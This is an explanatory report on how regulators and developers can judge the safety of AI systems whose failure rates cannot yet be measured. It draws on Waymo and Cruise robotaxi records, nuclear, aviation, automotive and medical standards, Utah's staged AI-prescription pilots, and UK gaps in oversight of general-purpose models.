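Waymo doesn't publish separate crash rates for its new sixth-generation system, which uses different hardware. The flood recall covered 3,791 robotaxis from both the fifth and sixth generations, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Both generations therefore shared at least one weakness, but the recall doesn't show whether the new system crashes more or less often than the old one.

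### Problems within the old limits

Some recalls concerned ordinary city driving, where Waymo already had a long record. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor collisions with obstacles such as chains and gates. That December it issued another recall over how its cars behaved around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to, and then drove on before the lights went off.

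Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after the company said it had made the updates. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says the agency did so because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix.

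That is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but the fix may still have helped. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 171 million in all the years before. Because the cars were driving so much more, most incidents could have come after the fix even if each mile had become safer. To tell whether the fix helped, investigators would have to compare the number of incidents per stopped school bus the cars met before and after it.

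A car that correctly stops for a school bus, then sets off again while children may be crossing, has a specific fault that engineers can look for and correct. Waymo could be right that it outperforms human drivers, since many people pass school buses illegally and the company reported no collisions. But neither this nor an overall crash rate 82% below the human rate justifies leaving the fault uncorrected.

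The second recall of November 2026 concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. In January, a Waymo car had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. These events are too few to change the crash statistics, but they help identify situations in which the statistics hadn't settled whether the cars were safe. Little of the total mileage involves children near schools or officers at junctions.

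### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a General Motors company, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until October 2023. One night that month, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, its usual response to a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Few testers would have thought to include this sequence of events, and Cruise could have driven many millions of miles without meeting it, so a longer test would probably not have helped. Analyzing the fallback might have. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and engineers could have asked what would happen if the car pulled over after the software misjudged what kind of collision had occurred, as it did here. It is usually safer for a robotaxi that has just hit something it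 can't identify to stay put and call for help, although even that can be dangerous on a fast road.

California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, and Hawkins (2023) reports that the state considered the company's cars "not safe for public operation". Cruise ended driverless operation that month.

Cruise's wider record is hard to compare with Waymo's because Cruise didn't publish its mileage in the same detail. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo cars. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 reportable driverless crashes (22%) and 10 of Waymo's 64 (16%). Those shares are too close to distinguish with so few crashes. Waymo's good results are not evidence that another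 company's robotaxis are safe.

The San Francisco comparison also included test cars with a human supervisor on board. These cars crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers, and more often than driverless Waymo cars. A supervised car's record reflects the person and the software together, so it could overstate how safe the software would be alone. It could also understate the software's safety if developers keep supervisors in the cars that are least ready to drive without them.

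### Which approach the record supports

The best argument for prediction is that an early estimate held up. After 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's staff found that its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. After 271.3 million miles, the figure is 82%. An extrapolation from the early data would have been about right for the next 264 million miles, through many software updates and expansion into new cities, even though in theory each update could have invalidated the earlier results. The methods changed slightly between the two estimates, but far too little to explain an 80% difference.

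People who favour constraints can answer that Waymo chose the conditions in which the estimate held. The cars kept to mapped city streets without snow, and remote staff were available to advise them. When Waymo added freeways, its city record couldn't be used to predict what would happen in construction zones. The June software fix, which relied on better recognition, didn't prevent further incidents. A ban on freeway trips will prevent them, because a route planner can enforce it from a map without recognising cones.

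However, constraints can't explain the low crash rate on city streets. A robotaxi in San Francisco can steer into a cyclist at any moment, and nothing in its operational design domain prevents that. Robotaxis there have had few serious crashes because the AI drives well, and people know this only because they measured its performance.

Combining the two approaches therefore has the strongest support. Limits on where the cars go keep future driving similar enough to past driving for a measured crash rate to remain useful, and the measurements show whether the AI drives safely within those limits. Waymo describes a similar process, in which it approves each release through a safety case and later uses the crash record to check that process.

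The combination is weakest just after a company widens the limits, when the old measurements no longer apply and there are few new ones. In confidence bootstrapping, a company starts with a few cars and adds more as evidence accumulates. Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the June fix. That was too soon for public driving to show whether the cars would now recognise a closed lane, so the company's confidence must have come mostly from simulation and other tests. The autumn incidents suggest that those tests didn't include enough of the closures the cars later met.

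## What regulators accept when a failure rate cannot be shown

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow an AI system before anyone can measure how often it will cause serious harm. Refusing every such system could also do harm, since some would be safer than what they replace. Most regulators therefore accept substitutes for a measured failure rate, such as evidence of careful development, a limit on what the system can do, or a plan to introduce it in stages. None of these converts directly into a failure rate, and industries vary in how much they rely on each.

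### Good engineering as evidence in nuclear power

UK nuclear regulators faced this problem with ordinary software long before machine learning. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts, described in Adelard's report for the regulator. Production excellence means showing that the developer worked to a high standard at every step from the first specification to the finished system. Independent confidence building is a thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, adds that the independent assessors should use different methods from the developer's, which makes them less likely to repeat the developer's oversights.

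For a program that shuts down a pump when the pressure gets too high, the developer would show where the pressure limit came from, how reviewers checked the code against it, and how engineers dealt with each fault they found. An outside team might then analyse the code with its own tools and simulate 3,000 dangerous rises in pressure. If the program handled them all, the simulations alone would support a claim of about one failure in a thousand demands. Confidence in a lower failure rate would have to come from the other evidence.

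Nuclear operators still need numbers under this approach, because the risk model they use to estimate how likely an accident is requires a failure rate for each system, including its software. A research review for ONR recommended guidance on how independent checks could support best estimates of those rates. Someone therefore has to use a good deal of judgement to turn evidence about quality into a figure.

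Adelard finds that AI weakens both parts of the case. Standards for conventional software record the practices that reduced errors in earlier projects, but AI developers work in varied and experimental ways, and a standard for AI might soon be out of date. Following a standard would also achieve less, because a trained network has no readable design for developers to check. Outside assessors can prove that the program running the network will not crash, but testing is usually their only way to examine what the network has learned.

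ONR has explored how it might regulate AI but has not yet set separate rules. In May 2026 it published the results of a seven-month trial that focused on computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026). The report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will assess any real application under existing policy. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes a programme of further work. For now, a company that wants to use AI in a safety role has to meet expectations written for conventional software.

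### Comparing risks under ALARP

A company that can't show a failure rate can also argue from the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test, which lets it compare the AI with the alternatives. Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, but that using one might still be justified if it removes more risk than it adds.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough for this comparison. Suppose the robot that spares workers a weekly trip into a radioactive building sometimes gets stuck, and the workers who fetch it each time receive three times the radiation dose of an ordinary inspection. The robot reduces the total dose as long as it gets stuck on fewer than one trip in three. If it completes 29 trial trips without getting stuck, the operator can be 95% confident that it gets stuck on no more than one trip in ten. At that rate, workers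 would receive the dose of about 16 ordinary inspections a year instead of 52.

Twenty-nine trips would be far too little evidence for a reactor shutdown system, but they are enough here because the AI only has to do better than a fairly dangerous alternative. The calculation also holds only if getting stuck is the worst thing the robot can do. If it could knock over a container of waste, the operator would need separate evidence that this risk was tolerable.

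The operator would also have to consider other ways to reduce the dose, such as a remote-controlled robot, which might get stuck less often because a person steers it. If that robot cost slightly more and avoided most of the remaining dose, the operator would probably have to choose it over the AI. The operator could reject it only if the extra cost were grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

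Inspectors usually first ask whether a company has followed relevant good practice, meaning measures the industry and its regulators already accept. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes the report of an earlier ONR trial, which found "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI. A company therefore has to argue more of its case from first principles.

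The interpretation of the test may also change. In March 2026, the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) promised an independent panel to review how the nuclear industry interprets tolerable risk, and said regulators would revise their guidance to support proportionate decisions. Ministers say this will not reduce protection for workers or the public. A more proportionate approach could help uses such as the inspection robot, where the benefits are clear and failures do little harm, but it wouldn't provide the missing evidence for an AI that could cause a major accident.

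### Process and argument in aviation and cars

Aviation also relies on process evidence for software. The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to failure conditions of aircraft systems, but DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns no failure rate to a program. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more serious, from 26 if the effects would be minor to 71 if they would be catastrophic.

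Some of these objectives mean little for a neural network. For the most critical software, developers have to show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. A handful of images might do this for an image classifier, because the same arithmetic handles every image and nearly everything the network has learned is in its weights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that adds "learning assurance" to the usual process. Developers define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training and test data cover them, and check that the network still behaves as expected on the aircraft's own computer. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also sets out a gradual approach, starting with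 lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards.

Learning assurance is sensible, but nobody knows how much it lowers the failure rate. Regulators have some reason to trust the older software rules, because airlines have flown safely for decades with software developed under them. Neural networks in critical roles have no comparable record.

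Standards for road vehicles leave more of the decision to the developer. ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring a measured rate. It covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian in glare. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, perhaps that the car should injure no more people per mile than human drivers do, and works out a validation target, such as the number of miles to drive without an injury. Because the standard sets neither figure, two companies could follow it and aim for quite different levels of safety.

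UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for performance. It gives developers long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, and requires an independent assessment of the case. Developers must also track signs that any of their claims is false. If a robotaxi company claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, each time a car enters one counts against the claim, even if nobody gets hurt.

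ISO/PAS 8800, which Adelard includes in its survey of international standards, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers the requirements for the AI, the data, testing and monitoring of the vehicle in use. Like UL 4600, it makes gaps in the evidence harder to overlook, but people still have to judge when the evidence is good enough.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

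Medical regulators traditionally approve a particular version of a device, which is awkward for developers who want to keep retraining it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. The plan describes each intended change, how the developer will make and test it, and its risks. Changes within an approved plan need no new application.

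For example, the maker of a network that detects pneumonia might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new scanners. Suppose the network has to miss fewer than 2% of patients with pneumonia. The plan could require each retrained version to miss no more than 12 of 1,000 new images from such patients. A version with a true miss rate of 2% would have less than a 4% chance of passing.

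The regulator has then approved a test without knowing its result, so the details of the test matter a great deal. If the developer can keep retraining until a version passes, the test offers much less protection. If 20 versions each miss 2% of cases, at least one is more likely than not to pass. A good plan would limit repeated attempts or require a second test of any version that passes. It should also require separate results for each type of scanner.

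The *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (September 2026), from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, organises its recommendations around proportionate regulation over a product's whole life, responsibility across the health system, and public trust. The commission's chairs, both doctors, call for evidence of an AI's benefits, safety and downstream consequences, not just its accuracy. For instance, a network might detect more pneumonia but still do harm if its false alarms delayed treatment for other patients.

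| Rules or guidance | Main substitute for a measured failure rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) | Production excellence and independent checks | Issued in December 2023, with a major review due in December 2026 |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | A documented process for data and training | Published in 2024; EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025 |
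| ISO 21448 | A safety criterion and test target set by the developer | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case with independent assessment | Third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument covering the AI, its data and its use | Published in 2024 as an interim specification |
| FDA change plans | Limits and tests that the regulator approves in advance | Final guidance first published in 2024 |
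| UK healthcare commission | Regulation over the product's whole life | Recommendations for a future framework |

### Staged permission for AI acne prescriptions

Utah has combined a strict limit with permission in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI can prescribe acne treatment to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes how the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and scores the severity of the acne. The state relaxes its licensing rules only for the uses in the company's approved proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that this is not an endorsement.

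ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. The table's last column shows what a record without serious errors would establish.

| Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length | Upper limit on the serious error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks | About 3% |
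| Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks | About 0.6% |
| Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given | Depends on how many cases physicians review |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Because the stages have minimum lengths, it can't reach the sampling stage before 28 December 2026.

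As for other trials without a failure, the limits come from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is now the number of patients and p is the chance of a serious error with each one. This gives 2.95% for 100 patients and 0.60% for 500. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering about 500 further patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and the limit to about 0.5%.

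An AI that made a serious error with 1 patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through all 500, so the second stage is a much stronger check. But an AI that made a serious error with 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through both stages. If the company then treated 100,000 people, about 100 would experience a serious error.

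### What the stages measure

The first stage can show how often the AI makes serious errors only if the company counts the prescriptions that the two physicians reject. Counting only patients who come to harm would measure the AI and the physicians together, since the physicians are there to stop bad prescriptions. The AI first prescribes alone in the second stage. If that stage covers 400 patients and none is seriously harmed, the result supports an upper limit of about 0.75% on the rate of serious harm, not 0.6%.

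The agreement target is a weaker test than it may appear. An AI that disagreed with physicians in 8% of cases would have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over the first 100 patients. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because two good dermatologists might choose different creams for the same patient, and all the reviewers might overlook the same warning sign. Since two physicians review each case in the first stage, the company could measure how often they disagree, which would help the state judge whether 95% is a demanding target.

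Sampling in the third stage is much less sensitive. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a month and makes one serious error a month that the patient doesn't notice. Each error has a 10% chance of being sampled, so a physician would take ten months on average to see the first one. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with errors that patients notice, but not with a skin condition that the AI has mistaken for acne and that gets worse without any obvious reaction to the cream.

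Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If the AI made no serious errors in those tests, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be about 0.03%, provided that the cases resembled those of the app's current patients and the company counted errors reliably. The adviser hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13, but the adults-only pilot will provide little evidence about teenagers.

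### What the restricted treatment list adds

Five hundred patients are too few to show how much harm an error can do, but a short list of treatments limits that harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe hormones or other drugs that patients swallow, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

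Suppose the state wants no more than 1 patient in 100,000 to suffer severe, lasting harm. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 patients without such harm. But if a mistaken prescription from the list causes severe harm at most 1 time in 1,000, the AI can make mistakes with up to 1% of patients and still meet the target. Showing that at the same confidence would take about 300 patients without a mistake.

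These figures are invented, but the example shows how the list makes a small trial more useful. The state can rely on existing evidence about the creams, which doctors have prescribed for decades, so the trial only has to test a modest claim about the AI. The existing evidence may understate the risk, because it mostly comes from patients whose doctors thought the cream was suitable, and patients who receive it by mistake might react worse.

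The list also makes most errors easier to reverse. A patient whose skin becomes sore can usually stop using the cream and recover. The state requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. This response is a reasonable safeguard when the likely harm is irritation, but a poor one for isotretinoin, because the first sign of a problem might be harm to a pregnancy.

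The pilot also has "hard stops", rules that block a prescription or send the patient to a physician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or organ impairment. The trial will provide little evidence about the rarer cases. If 1 applicant in 50 is pregnant, 500 applicants will include about ten such cases. Even if the system caught all ten, that would show only that it misses no more than about 26% of them.

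Engineers can check the rule itself by ordinary methods, because a few lines of software can block a prescription for any patient recorded as pregnant. However, the record can be wrong, because a patient may not know that she is pregnant or may answer carelessly. The stop for severe acne is open to common-cause failure if it depends on the AI's own reading of the photographs. A limit on drugs doesn't have this weakness, since ordinary software can reject any drug that isn't on the list, whatever the AI's assessment of the patient.

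The list can't prevent harm from a missed diagnosis. If the AI mistakes a skin cancer for a spot, even a harmless cream could delay proper treatment. Patients can contact a physician at any time, but they have to suspect a problem first. Small harms can also add up. Using clindamycin alone can encourage resistant bacteria, which a trial that counts serious harm to individual patients would not detect.

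### The dispute over prescription renewals

Utah's earlier pilot shows that the details of staged permission matter. The state allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. At first, physicians review every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If Doctronic meets its targets, physicians can review renewals afterwards instead, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

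In an April 2026 letter, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 members signed it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that members wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before pilots begin. The state declined to stop the pilot.

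The original agreement let the company apply to move to the second stage after 250 renewals in total. Utah's prescribing pilots cover between about 20 and 200 drugs, so those 250 could include very few renewals of the riskier ones. The state later required 250 renewals in each group of drugs before that group could advance. If none of the 250 involves a serious error, the upper limit on that group's serious error rate is about 1.2%. Under the old rule, the same limit would have applied to the average across all drugs, and the rate for one group could have been much higher.

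The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Removing them probably did more to assure safety than another few hundred renewals would have. A mistake with flecainide can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and neither 250 nor 500 successful renewals would show that such mistakes were rare enough.

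The figures can be more informative when they are reported separately for each type of decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required monthly figures for how often physicians agreed with the AI, with separate rates for requests it accepted and requests it refused. Separate rates matter because a wrong acceptance may be dangerous, while a wrong refusal usually just delays the patient's care. Suppose the AI accepts 90 of 100 requests and refuses 10, and physicians disagree with it five times. The overall agreement rate would be 95% whether all five were dangerous acceptances or needless refusals.

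Sunil reports that some medical experts would allow AI to prescribe if it met standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. That is a reasonable aim, but a medical licence isn't based on a measured failure rate either. Doctors qualify through years of study, examinations and supervised practice. Examinations can be good evidence of a doctor's competence because people who can answer difficult questions usually have related skills, but an AI may do very well in an examination and still make a mistake that no doctor would. Supervised practice is easier to adapt to AI, and Utah's stages are a short version of it.

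### General-purpose models without an agreed threshold

Developers of general-purpose models can't give regulators a simple list of uses, because people use these models for a huge range of tasks. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the lack of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in British rules. Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models. Its AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and tests models that developers choose to share, so it may not see a model before release.

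Several of the other gaps limit what better evidence could achieve. The committee finds that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Suppose a developer shows with 95% confidence that its model gives dangerous help in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 malicious requests. Without a threshold, the government has no agreed way to decide whether that rate is low enough. The committee finds that the government also lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment if it decides the rate is too high. No one is required to verify the developer's figure independently.

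The committee wants the government to make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Its proposals include targeted laws for known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. These recommendations place no new duties on developers unless the government acts. A general duty would cover hazards lawmakers hadn't foreseen, but courts and regulators would still have to decide how much evidence a developer needed.

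Staged permission could work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer could offer it first to a few hundred organisations, watch how they use it, and withdraw it if something went seriously wrong. The committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model this way after publishing its weights. Anyone can then copy the model and run it without supervision, so the evidence has to be good enough before the developer publishes the weights.
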